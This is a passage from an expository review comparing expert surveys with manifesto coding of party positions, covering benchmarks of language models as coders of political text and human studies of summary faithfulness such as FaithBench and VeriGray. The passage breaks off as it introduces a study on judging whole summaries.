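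Lindstädt and colleagues compared the mean, median and mode of expert ratings by setting true positions for 100 parties and simulating ratings of them 1,000 times. Adding experts made the estimates less noisy, but the mean was biased with both five experts and 20. The median recovered the true relationship almost perfectly. The mode, or most common score, did best with 15 experts.

A different problem arises when experts split into two camps. Experts who placed France's Front National on economic policy used almost the whole scale, with most answers around 2 to 3 or 8 to 10. The mean put the party at centre-right, where few experts had placed it. Poland's Civic Platform had a similar mean, but experts agreed that it was centre-right.

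Lindstädt and colleagues suggest that such a split can arise when most experts regard a radical right party's economic programme as right-wing, while others see support for state intervention and subsidies as left-wing. They say that neither group is wrong. In a second simulation, they gave some experts a mirror-image view of certain extreme parties and treated the majority's view as the truth. The median and mode again beat the mean, though all three were now biased. This result depends partly on treating the majority as correct, which favours measures that follow the majority.

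The median can also be unstable when two camps are nearly equal. If nine experts answer 2, 2, 3, 3, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10, the median is 8. If the expert who answered 8 had answered 3 instead, the median would fall to 3, but the mean only from 6.2 to 5.7. No single number describes such a party well, so researchers should report the split.

When Lindstädt and colleagues replaced the mean with the median or mode in the Chapel Hill data, the order of parties changed in between 20% and 50% of countries, depending on the survey year and the scale. They also re-analysed a 2014 study by Adams, Ezrow and Somer-Topcu, which estimated how strongly citizens' perceptions of parties' positions on European integration followed the shifts that experts recorded.

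| Expert scores used | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.263 | 0.092 |
| Median, with resampling | 0.150 | 0.087 |
| Mode, with resampling | 0.107 | 0.071 |
| Mean, only parties with strong agreement | 0.215 | 0.117 |

The effect fell to 57% of its original size with the median and 41% with the mode, and neither was statistically significant. But Lindstädt and colleagues also drew repeated random samples of the experts' answers to account for uncertainty, which adds noise and would shrink the effect even with the mean. They conclude that the original finding depends partly on how researchers combine the answers of experts who disagree, not that it was wrong.

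### Comparing manifesto scores with expert placements

Hanretty compared V-Party's left-right placements with the logarithmic version of the manifesto index across about 2,500 pairs of scores. The correlation was 0.54, which he calls "pretty lousy" for two attempts to measure the same concept. This means that one measure accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other.

He cautions against concluding from this figure alone that the measures conflict. Random error in either one lowers their correlation, even if both are measuring the same thing. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without such errors:

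corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Correcting for unreliability with Hanretty's estimates, 0.64 for V-Party and 0.78 for the manifesto data, raises the correlation to 0.76. But the mistake in his reliability formula, described earlier, makes both estimates too low. Without the mistake, they would be as high as 0.87 and 0.95, and the corrected correlation could be as low as 0.59.

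Hanretty puts more trust in a more detailed model, which allows the size of the error to differ between parties. This model also makes a small correction, raising the estimated effect of V-Party scores on manifesto scores by about an eighth. A V-Party reliability of 0.87 would raise the estimate by about 15%, and a reliability of 0.64 would raise it by more than 50%.

The known random errors therefore explain only a small part of the gap. They do not include manifesto coders' systematic errors, which the bootstrap cannot detect. If the true reliability of the manifesto scores were 0.70, for example, the corrected correlation would be about 0.69, still well below 1.

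Party positions estimated from manifestos can match expert surveys much more closely. In the British study that compared experts with crowds, the experts' sentence-by-sentence coding correlated at above 0.8 with independent expert surveys. The texts came from only three parties in one country, which makes close agreement easier. The coders also used scales much like those in the surveys, whereas the Manifesto Project's index comes from counts of policy categories.

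The categories matter a great deal, as can be seen with immigration. *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* (Ruedin 2017) describes Ruedin and Laura Morales's comparison of methods on 283 manifestos from seven European countries. The Manifesto Project's scores matched expert placements poorly. They did worse than a crude measure that counted only how much parties wrote about immigration, on the assumption that parties write more when they are more opposed.

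When people coded the same manifestos with questions designed for immigration, their results agreed well with the experts, so the manifestos themselves were not the problem. This was true whether they coded sentence by sentence or filled in a checklist for the whole text. The project's codebook had no separate category for immigration before 2014, so researchers had been using codes that combined it with other subjects. Ruedin expected the newer categories to work better.

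### When both measures are right

Manifesto scores and expert placements can also differ without either being wrong, because they describe different things. A manifesto score describes the programme a party chose to publish before an election. Experts judge where the party's leadership stands, and they may give more weight to what the party did in office. Suppose a party that has cut taxes for ten years publishes a cautious manifesto devoted mainly to hospitals and schools. Its manifesto score may be close to the centre, while experts place it at 8 out of 10.

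Timing can add to the difference. In 2020, V-Party's experts rated elections as far back as 1970, so they knew what each party did after publishing its manifesto. Someone coding the manifesto would have only its promises to judge by.

Adams, Ezrow and Somer-Topcu's study of European integration supports the idea that experts capture something beyond manifestos. The study used expert placements to represent the wide range of information that reaches citizens. Citizens' perceptions followed the shifts that experts recorded, but showed no clear relationship with shifts in manifestos for European elections. The manifesto scores also contain error, so the contrast is only suggestive.

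*Measuring the Ideology of Political Parties Worldwide* (Lavallée, Marx and colleagues, 2025) combines expert surveys and manifestos in a database of more than 4,000 parties in 180 countries. This greatly extends coverage, but a user who compares an expert-based score with a manifesto-based one could mistake a difference in method for a difference between parties.

### Judging the author instead of the document

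An informed person checking a summary may judge the author rather than the text, as experts do in these surveys. The experiment with randomly assigned party names showed that even coders reading the text are influenced by their beliefs about a party. A checker who knows the party well has more such beliefs to draw on.

For example, a party known for its hostility to immigration might promise only faster asylum decisions in its manifesto. If a model summarizes the manifesto as calling for less immigration, an expert may accept the summary because it fits the party's reputation, although the text does not support it. The same expert may reject a faithful summary as misleading if it states that the manifesto contains no target for reducing immigration. These opposite mistakes could cancel out in the model's overall error rate, even though both verdicts were wrong.

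Agreement between checkers would not reveal the problem if they all knew the party's reputation. Asking each of them to point to the supporting passage would be a better test. V-Dem's experts do not have to do anything similar. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, notes that they give scores without recording the factual basis. She and her co-authors propose using language models to prepare background information with references for the experts to verify.

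Researchers could also show some checkers the manifesto and summary under an invented party name, much as a vignette describes a party with no reputation. If the verdicts changed with the name, the checkers would have been relying on something outside the text.

The same distinction matters when researchers test language models against expert surveys. Rovny and colleagues note that Chapel Hill placements are the standard benchmark for these tests. A model that matches the experts may have learned a party's reputation without reading its manifesto accurately.

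## Language models tested as coders of political text

A model that sees only a statement, without the party's name, can make little use of the party's reputation. In November 2026, Li and Fang gave models single statements from the Manifesto Project's data, without party names, and compared the models' codes with the official ones. Other researchers have asked models to score every sentence of a manifesto and averaged the scores, or have asked about parties without supplying any text. Models do far better on some of these tasks than on others.

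### Coding one statement at a time

Li and Fang's test, ManifestoBench, uses the 150,000 quasi-sentences that they checked for conflicting codes. They come from 48 countries and are in 32 languages, and about a fifth are in English. Each model received the titles of the 56 categories, some rules for choosing between them and eight short examples, followed by a quasi-sentence in its original language. The model had to reply with one code.

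Four low-cost models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, coded the full set. Li and Fang also tested a stronger model from each company on a shared sample of 30,000 statements.

| Low-cost model | Right code | Right domain | Stronger model | Right code | Right domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 34.1% | 53.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31.9% | 56.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 65.4% |
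| Qwen Flash | 30.7% | 54.6% | Qwen3.8 Max | 41.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.9% | 38.1% | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 30.9% | 53.1% |

All eight models did much better than random choice, which would give the right code 1.8% of the time. But even the best model missed more than half of the codes. In about two thirds of their errors, the stronger models put the statement in the wrong domain.

An error of that kind is not always a gross misreading. The most common confusion in all eight models was coding Anti-Growth Economy statements as Environmental Protection. The two categories belong to different domains, but the codebook's anti-growth category includes calls for sustainable development, which many readers would file under the environment. The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models miscoded 60% to 64% of anti-growth statements this way, compared with 38% to 51% for their low-cost counterparts,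 so a better model can follow the codebook less closely on a particular category.

The table lists this and other frequent confusions, with the effect that one such error has on the left-right index of a 100-statement manifesto.

| Official code | Model's code | How often | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Growth Economy | Environmental Protection | 38% to 64% of such statements, across all eight models | 0 |
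| Political Authority | No political content | 21% to 39%, in five models | 1 point |
| Labour Groups: Positive | Welfare State Expansion | 38%, Mistral Small 4 | 0 |
| Labour Groups: Positive | Economic Goals | 28%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1 point |
| Economic Growth | Economic Goals | 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0 |
| Incentives for firms | Market Regulation | 27%, Qwen Flash | 2 points |
| Equality | Welfare State Expansion | 21%, Qwen3.8 Max | 1 point |

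Some of these choices could also divide people, as with Labour Groups and Economic Goals in the New Zealand passage.

### Telling the model the right domain

A model might assign the wrong code because it picks the wrong domain or because it cannot tell neighbouring categories apart. To separate these problems, Li and Fang gave the four low-cost models the same 30,000 statements under different conditions. In one, the model had to choose a domain before a code. In two others, they told the model the correct domain and listed either all 56 titles or only those in that domain.

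| Right code | Code chosen directly | Domain chosen first | Told the domain, all titles listed | Told the domain, only its titles listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 34.1% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31.9% | 34.0% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen Flash | 30.7% | 31.5% | 42.7% | 53.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.9% | 29.6% | 45.9% | 50.2% |

Choosing the domain first barely helped three of the four models, presumably because they chose the same wrong domains as before. Telling the models the correct domain helped all four a lot, but they still chose the wrong code 45% to 50% of the time, even with an average of only eight codes to choose from. Always picking the most common code in the domain would have been right 23% of the time.

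The length of the list also mattered. GPT-5.4 nano gained almost 14 points when Li and Fang removed the titles from other domains, although it already had the information to rule them out. Some of its errors therefore came from how the choices were presented rather than from the statement.

Even when the models identified the right domain, they had the most difficulty choosing the right code for economic statements. In all eight models, the gap between the share of statements assigned to the right domain and the share given the right code was largest for the economy, at 28 to 46 percentage points.

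Training on the project's own codes improves the results. ManifestoBERTa, a smaller model that the Manifesto Project trained on its coded statements and released in 2023, chose the right code for 51.9% of 51,716 statements. GPT-5.4 nano, the best of the low-cost models on these statements, reached 33.7%. Li and Fang had removed every manifesto in ManifestoBERTa's training data and any statement that matched the training text exactly. A model trained on coded examples can learn conventions that a list of titles leaves out, as well as any habits the coders share.

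### How the models compare with people

The trained coders in the 2012 experiment matched the master coding on 47% of the statements in one excerpt and 60% in the other. The best models appear to perform at roughly that level, though the tests differ in several ways, most of which probably put the models at a disadvantage.

ManifestoBench over-represents rare codes. Welfare statements are common in real manifestos, and every model was most accurate in that domain, so accuracy on a typical manifesto could well be higher. The models also received each statement alone, whereas the codebook instructs human coders to read the whole paragraph. They were given category titles instead of the full definitions, although attaching the complete handbook did not help in Li and Fang's pilot runs.

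Most of the models also ran with little or no reasoning, the intermediate text a model can write before it answers. More reasoning raised the accuracy of Mistral Small 4 from 20.9% to 34.6% but added less than three points for the other low-cost models. Li and Fang did not test more reasoning with the stronger models. They chose models and settings a research team could afford to use on a large collection, so their results do not show what the most capable models of late 2026 can do.

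The answer keys differ too. The 2012 coders were scored against a master coding, while the models were scored against the codes of whichever coder had worked on each manifesto. Some of those codes are probably wrong. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, read 62 manifesto statements that a small model had coded and judged the official code incorrect for 8% of them.

A fair comparison would need several people to code the same statements as the models, under the same conditions. Nobody has done this for ManifestoBench, so its agreement ceiling is unknown. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, estimated a ceiling for a different task, in which people read two survey answers about interest rates and picked the more knowledgeable one. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 75% of the time, and no fixed set of answers could have matched more than 87% of people's judgments.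 JEV, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, matched 80%, so it agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. This is possible because the ceiling is higher than the rate at which two people agree. The true ceiling is probably below 87%, because most pairs had only two or three judges.

### The same accuracy with different answers

A model's individual answers can also change even when its accuracy barely does. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Li and Fang raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 for three of the low-cost models, each with low and high reasoning. Accuracy changed by less than one point in all six comparisons, but between 24% and 36% of the individual answers changed.

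For example, suppose a model codes 1,000 statements twice and gets 330 right the first time and 328 the second.

| First run | Second run | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 290 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different code | 172 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same code | 460 |

The model has changed 250 of its answers (25%), but its accuracy has moved by only 0.2 points. It lost about as many right answers as it gained, and replacing one wrong code with another does not affect the score.

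A change unrelated to the statement can have a similar effect. When Li and Fang reversed the order of the codes within each domain, GPT-5.4 nano changed 24% of its answers on 5,000 statements, but its accuracy moved by only 0.3 points.

Models can also give different answers to the same request. Li and Fang ran each temperature setting only once, so they could not measure this. Denney and DiGiuseppe sent some requests twice to GPT-6 Luna, a current low-cost OpenAI model, at temperature 0, and got the same answer 95% to 97% of the time. If the models Li and Fang tested are similarly consistent, most of the changes Li and Fang saw came from the temperature.

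Repeating a question is therefore an easy way to find out which answers depend on chance. If a model's code for a statement changes from run to run, a single run is poor evidence of what the statement means. But a stable answer can still be wrong. In the example, the model gave the same wrong code twice for 460 statements.

### Scoring whole manifestos

Models do much better at estimating the position of a whole document. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave models one manifesto sentence at a time and asked them to place it on an economic policy scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The model could reply "NA" if the sentence was about something else. They averaged the numerical replies to get the manifesto's score. They did the same for social policy, on a scale from liberal to conservative.

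Le Mens and Gallego had language models score the 18 British manifestos that experts and crowds had coded for the 2016 study, and compared the models' scores with the experts'. In September 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test with three newer models.

| Model | Correlation with experts, economic policy | Correlation with experts, social policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in the original study | 0.98 | 0.94 |
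| GPT-6 Luna | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| JEV | 0.97 | 0.92 |

These manifestos and their expert scores have been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Le Mens and Gallego therefore also tested GPT-4 on tweets that members of the US Congress posted after its training data ended. Its scores correlated at 0.90 with the average rating from about 20 people per tweet. The correlation was lower within each party, at 0.69 for Democrats' tweets and 0.68 for Republicans', as it is easier to tell the parties apart than to rank tweets from the same party.

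Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, tested models on the sentences behind such document scores. The models labelled 13,304 economic sentences from the British manifestos as left-wing, neutral or right-wing, and Ncib used F1 to compare their labels with the experts' most common choice. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the sentences with a given label and rarely applies that label to others. GPT-4o's F1 was between 0.64 and 0.68 for each label, but its scores for whole manifestos correlated with the experts' at 0.97.

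Many of the disputed sentences are short or vague. Experts and GPT-4o both coded "We will give patients more choice" as right-wing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash coded it as left-wing, or as neutral when the instructions included a few examples. For a promise to help small firms with an investment scheme and tax incentives, the experts chose neutral, GPT-4o right-wing and Gemini left-wing, and all three answers are defensible.

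### When sentence errors cancel out

Averaging removes a model's errors for the same reason it removes a crowd's, provided the errors go in both directions. In an invented example, three parties publish manifestos of 400 sentences each, with true positions of 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of error | Party A | Party B | Party C | Correlation with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
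| None | 30 | 50 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Each sentence is 20 points off, in a random direction | 31 | 49 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Each sentence is 15 points too far right | 45 | 65 | 85 | 1.00 |
| A quarter of B's sentences are 40 points too far right | 30 | 60 | 70 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the standard error of each manifesto's score is 20/√400, or one point, so errors that would make the judgment of a single sentence unreliable almost cancel out in the average. In the third row, the errors don't cancel at all. The model puts a left-of-centre party near the middle and a centrist party on the right, but the correlation is perfect because the distances between parties are correct.

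The model in the last row misreads one kind of promise, such as more choice in public services, that only party B makes often. It therefore places B halfway between B's true position and C's. The correlation is still 0.96, within the range researchers report for British manifestos. A high correlation shows that a model separates left from right across a set of documents, but it doesn't rule out a serious misreading of one party.

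Comparisons within a party are a harder test. Ncib found that GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell to 0.09 across the six Conservative manifestos. Its correlation with crowd workers on the same six was 0.84, so its scores were not simply noise. When a correlation covers only six documents with similar positions, a change in one or two scores can alter it greatly. Ncib also compared two different kinds of score, average ratings for people and the logarithm of the ratio of right-wing to left-wing sentences for models.

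People will rarely ask an AI assistant about a manifesto one sentence at a time. Le Mens and Gallego got less accurate positions when they gave a model the whole manifesto in one request, though doing the same with sets of senators' tweets made little difference. They advise researchers to check any new use against human coding instead of relying on the high correlations in their own study.

### Ordering parties and placing them

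Models answering from memory produce results like the third row of the example, where the order is right and the positions are wrong. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much emphasis four parties in Japan and four in South Korea placed on issues such as the military or environmental protection, without supplying any manifesto. The answer key was the share of each party's manifesto that the Manifesto Project's coders had assigned to the issue, divided into four bands: below 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 10%, and above 10%.

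Some questions asked which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most or least. Others asked how much one party emphasised an issue and offered four answers, from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". Attia and Chudziak compared the models with a strategy of always giving the same answer.

| Task | Models right | Best fixed answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
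| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party in the correct band | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party in the correct band or a neighbouring one | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ordered parties much better than a fixed answer would, but placed them less accurately. Their mistakes mostly went in one direction, so averaging their answers would not bring them closer to the truth. They described an issue as a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases, while the coding supported this in 34%.

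When Attia and Chudziak stated the correct bands in the question, the models placed parties correctly 95.6% of the time. This shows that the models could use the scale and suggests that they lacked the information. People often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but they rarely state what percentage of a manifesto concerns welfare.

The wording may also explain some of the upward shift. The models saw descriptions instead of percentages, and a party could treat defence as a core priority while giving it 4% of its manifesto. If a model called defence a core priority for that party, the answer key would mark it wrong even though it had not misrepresented the party.

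Denney and DiGiuseppe also gave GPT-6 Luna the names of two European parties at a time, without their manifestos, and asked it to choose the more right-wing one. The resulting scale correlated with placements from expert surveys at an average of 0.84 over eight election years. Its correlation with manifesto scores was only 0.48 to 0.65.

### The codebook and the everyday meaning of its labels

Attia and Chudziak had to leave "Economic Goals" out of their main results. The models took the category's title in its ordinary sense and confidently described it as a top priority for parties with detailed economic programmes. But it is the codebook's catch-all category for the economy, so a detailed programme lowers the share of a party's text that falls under it.

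Halterman and Keith investigated whether models rely on their general idea of a word even when they are given a project's definition. They point out that projects define the same word differently. One database of US protests counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests, while another widely used scheme excludes them. A model that relies on a general idea of protest will code these rallies the same way for both projects, so at least one set of results will be wrong.

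Researchers tested small open models from 2023 and 2024 with three political science codebooks. In the most revealing tests, they used a codebook for news reports of violence in Pakistan and changed the instructions in ways that should not cause problems for a coder who follows the definitions.

- **Generic labels:** they replaced names such as "riot" with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1". The models became less accurate.
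- **Swapped labels:** they attached each name to another category's definition. The models again did worse, because they were partly following the names.
- **An invented exclusion:** they added a rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the text. A model passed only if it rejected the category when both were present and kept it otherwise. The models performed poorly.

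The same problem appeared with a manifesto statement in favour of more money for education. The codebook explicitly excludes education from its positive welfare category, but one model still coded the statement as welfare and gave education as an alternative. The models' F1 on manifestos was at most 0.21. Training one of them on coded statements raised its F1 from 0.15 to 0.38.

Newer models make better use of definitions. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models sort 37,709 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database into nine types of attack, first with only the names of the types and then with the database's codebook.

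| Model | Accuracy: names only | Accuracy: with codebook | Assassinations found: names only | Assassinations found: with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.9% | 74.3% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0% | 68.9% | 28% | 75% |
| JEV | 71.5% | 72.1% | 29% | 54% |

The database reserves "assassination" for attacks on specific, prominent people. If such an attack involves a bomb, the codebook gives assassination priority over bombing. This rule is not apparent from the category names, and all three models found many more assassinations once they had it. They also missed more bombings, which is why overall accuracy rose so little.

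The codebook did not help the models identify incidents that the database's coders had labelled "Unknown". Given its definitions, the models found between 1% and 3% of these, while ConfliBERT, which was trained on the database's earlier codes, found 55%. Denney and DiGiuseppe suggest that what a code means in practice is partly learned from examples. A model can therefore apply the written rules and still choose a different code from the coders, because they followed a convention that the rules do not fully convey.

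## Studies in which people judge whether a summary is faithful

People who check summaries also follow conventions that their instructions may leave out, most importantly about how much general knowledge a reader may bring to the source. A checker takes one sentence of the summary at a time, finds the passages in the source that could support it, and decides whether they do. Someone then has to combine these judgments into one for the whole summary.

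Many judgments about whether a summary is faithful are easy. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used both of the following examples to instruct the people who labelled its summaries. If a source mentions only that penguins cannot fly and the summary claims that no birds can, every careful reader will object. Readers may differer over a train that is two hours and 45 minutes late in the source and almost three hours late in the summary.

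### Errors that some readers accept

FaithBench contains 750 summaries that ten language models wrote from the same 75 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting unsupported statements, marked any text that the passage did not support, explained why, and sorted it into three categories. Unmarked text counted as consistent with the passage. At least two annotators read each summary.

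| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | The passage contradicts the statement, or nothing supports it | Someone ordered a pizza | The pizza is delicious |
| Benign | The passage does not support the statement, but general knowledge or common sense does, and a reader would accept it | Tesla's Model S sells for $79,000 | Tesla makes the Model S |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is an error at all | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |

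To measure agreement, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that an annotator had used anywhere in it. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha for different sets of categories.

| Categories | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Only the last value is below Krippendorff's lower benchmark of 0.667. The annotators agreed fairly well about clear errors and less well once they also had to identify borderline ones. The label "questionable" itself partly explains the low agreement on it, because an annotator who feels sure of a verdict has no reason to use it.

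These values describe the labels after discussion. The annotators first worked alone, and alpha in that round was as low as 0 in some cases. They then discussed their differences and were encouraged to keep their own verdicts if they were confident in them. Annotators who had overlooked an error could correct their labels, so the remaining disagreement is closer to irreducible than anything the 2012 manifesto experiment measured. But a confident colleague can also talk someone out of a defensible reading, which is one reason Krippendorff insists on independent coders.

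The summaries are also unusually hard to judge. Bao and colleagues kept only passages for which popular automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After a pilot, they removed material that required knowledge of European sports terms, which their annotators lacked. This probably reduced disagreement about outside knowledge.

Counting different labels as errors changes both the models' error rates and their ranking. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one error for four of the ten models.

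| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | 64% | 69% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better than Gemini 1.5 Flash if only unwanted errors count, but worse if benign ones count too. Claude often added information that was true or reasonable but absent from the passage.

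### VeriGray's categories

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague for annotators to apply consistently. They built a new collection, VeriGray, with stricter definitions. It uses FaithBench's documents and some of its summaries, and adds summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences.

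The definitions refer to a document D, a summary sentence s, and outside knowledge E. E covers facts about the world but not the vocabulary, grammar and usage that a reader needs to understand D. Ding and colleagues assume that D and E never contradict each other.

Annotators follow a decision tree. They first ask whether the sentence states a fact, which an offer of further help, for example, does not. If it does, they ask whether the document implies it. If so, they check whether everything in the sentence has a counterpart with the same meaning in the document, or whether the reader has to infer part of it. If the document does not imply the sentence, they look for a contradiction and search the web for facts that, combined with the document, would imply it. They must cite a reliable page for any such facts they find. If a sentence has several plausible readings, they go through the tree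 once for each.

| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D implies s, and each event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D implies s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | 13% |
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false | about 3% |
| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor its opposite, and D and E together do not imply s | 12% |
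| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the text lead to different labels | under 1% |
| No-Fact | s states no fact | the rest |

The first two labels count as faithful and total 74%. Contradicting and Fabricated count as unfaithful and total about 15%. Ding and colleagues put the remaining sentences with factual content in the "Not Sure" classes, and nearly all of these sentences are Out-Dependent.

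A summary sentence about the golfer Jack Nicklaus shows how a judgment can depend on outside knowledge. The document says that he first wore a green jacket in 1963, younger than anyone before him, and received his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Because the document never explains what a green jacket is, it neither implies nor contradicts this claim. A web search shows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, and the claim follows once that fact is added, so the label is Out-Dependent. A golf fan might never notice the missing step, but a reader who knew nothing about golf could not confirm the claim from the document.

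The golf fan could also challenge the label, because sports writers use "a green jacket" to mean a Masters title, much as people use "the crown" to mean a monarchy. If this is part of the phrase's meaning, readers may use it freely as vocabulary, and the sentence is Implicitly-Supported. The definitions contain no exact boundary between vocabulary and facts about the world.

Another document describes a chemical plant originally planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. The plan provoked a backlash over pollution in 2007, and the local government moved the plant to a more remote place. According to the summary, the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document explicitly supports this sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but the sentence is Fabricated if 2007 is the year of the relocation, because the document doesn't date the move.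 The label is therefore Ambiguous. Facts about China from outside the document wouldn't change the label, because the document might still support only one of the two readings.

Out-Dependent covers two situations that a reader may want to treat differently. In the golf example, the summary uses a fact about the world to interpret something the document reports. A summary could also add a fact that has no basis in the document, as in the earlier example where a summary of the National Party's manifesto adds that the party won the 1975 election. That addition would count as Out-Dependent too, because only outside knowledge establishes the result. A rule for checkers could accept the first kind of sentence and reject the second.

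The reported error rates depend heavily on whether Out-Dependent sentences count as errors. Across all the models, about 15% of sentences are unfaithful if checkers may use outside knowledge, and about 24% if they may use only the document. For GPT-5, about 6% are unfaithful and another 16% fall into the Not Sure classes, so a strict checker could report a rate of up to 22%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences, at 3%, and Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 32%. Bao and colleagues chose the documents for their difficulty, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary documents.

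### Successive review instead of independent readers

VeriGray's labels come from two graduate students who specialise in language processing. One student labelled each sentence and the other reviewed the label, so the two readings were not independent. Five language models then judged the same sentences, and the students rechecked those where any model's judgment differed from theirs. A colleague thanked in the acknowledgements also corrected dozens of errors.

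This procedure is good for catching mistakes, but it yields only one set of labels, so it cannot show how often two people would choose the same label from the definitions. A reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict may also be more likely to agree with it than someone who judges from scratch.

The share of ambiguous sentences is especially uncertain for this reason. A reader who sees only one meaning in a sentence will not label it Ambiguous, and a reviewer who reads it the same way will not correct the label. Two independent readers who saw different meanings would have given conflicting labels, which would have revealed the problem. The model check was also limited to sentences that the students had labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it could move sentences into the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous classes but not out of them.

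Ding and colleagues also compared their labels with FaithBench's for four sentences that they consider mislabelled.

| Summary sentence | FaithBench annotators | VeriGray label | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortlist is for the 2014 Booker Prize | All accepted it | Out-Dependent | The document mentions only the prize's 46th year |
| Turkey claims that a jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace | All called it unwanted | Ambiguous | The document has "its airspace", which may mean Turkey's or Syria's |
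| A plant's last explosion was in July 2013 | Two of three called it questionable | Out-Dependent | The document does not say whether there were later ones |
| A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one | Of four, two called it questionable and one benign | Fabricated | The record was for five holes-in-one by all players on one day |

FaithBench's annotators agreed unanimously on the first two sentences, but two other trained readers labelled both differently. Their labels are not always better. Most people would see no ambiguity in "its airspace" and would take it to mean Turkey's, since Turkey issued the warnings. The sentence about the record looks like a clear mistake by the model, but at least three of the four annotators gave it a milder label.

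### A larger share of ambiguous sentences

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, found far more ambiguity than the students who labelled VeriGray. Professional linguists read 770 sentences from meeting summaries and marked 131 of them (17%) as ambiguous, meaning that a sentence had more than one correct interpretation and these led to opposite verdicts on faithfulness.

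In a news summary that illustrates the definition, Angela Merkel makes a remark about Europe after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This can mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel spoke after two separate events, Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit itself. The source supports only the second reading.

The linguists chose from 16 types of ambiguity in three main groups.

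| Group | Share of the 131 sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 29% | The source has parents rescuing a boy from a pit, and the summary has them jumping in |
| Meaning | 29% | The source has a converted trawler, and the summary has a fishing boat |
| Context | 34% | The summary merges separate points or drops a qualification |
| Other | 7% | |

In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, two linguists working independently often disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous, meaning that it allowed more than one verdict. Kappa for these judgments was about 0.40. It rose to about 0.73 after two experts read both linguists' answers and made the final decision.

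The gap between 17% and under 1% has several possible causes. The linguists' definition is wider, covering vague wording and also common-sense inferences, some of which would be Out-Dependent in VeriGray. Meetings may also be harder to summarise clearly than short news passages. And the linguists had a long list of ambiguities to look for, while VeriGray's annotators used the label only when they noticed two readings themselves. Counting only the "meaning" group lowers the linguists' share to about 5% of all sentences, still several times VeriGray's figure.

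Removing the ambiguous sentences brought language models' verdicts closer to human ones in every set-up that Koupaee and colleagues tested. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore disagreements about sentences that a reader could reasonably judge faithful or unfaithful.

### One bad sentence in a good summary

Checkers often give a single verdict on a whole summary, and most researchers assume that checkers judge a summary unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou asked whether people do this or accept a summary that is mostly right.

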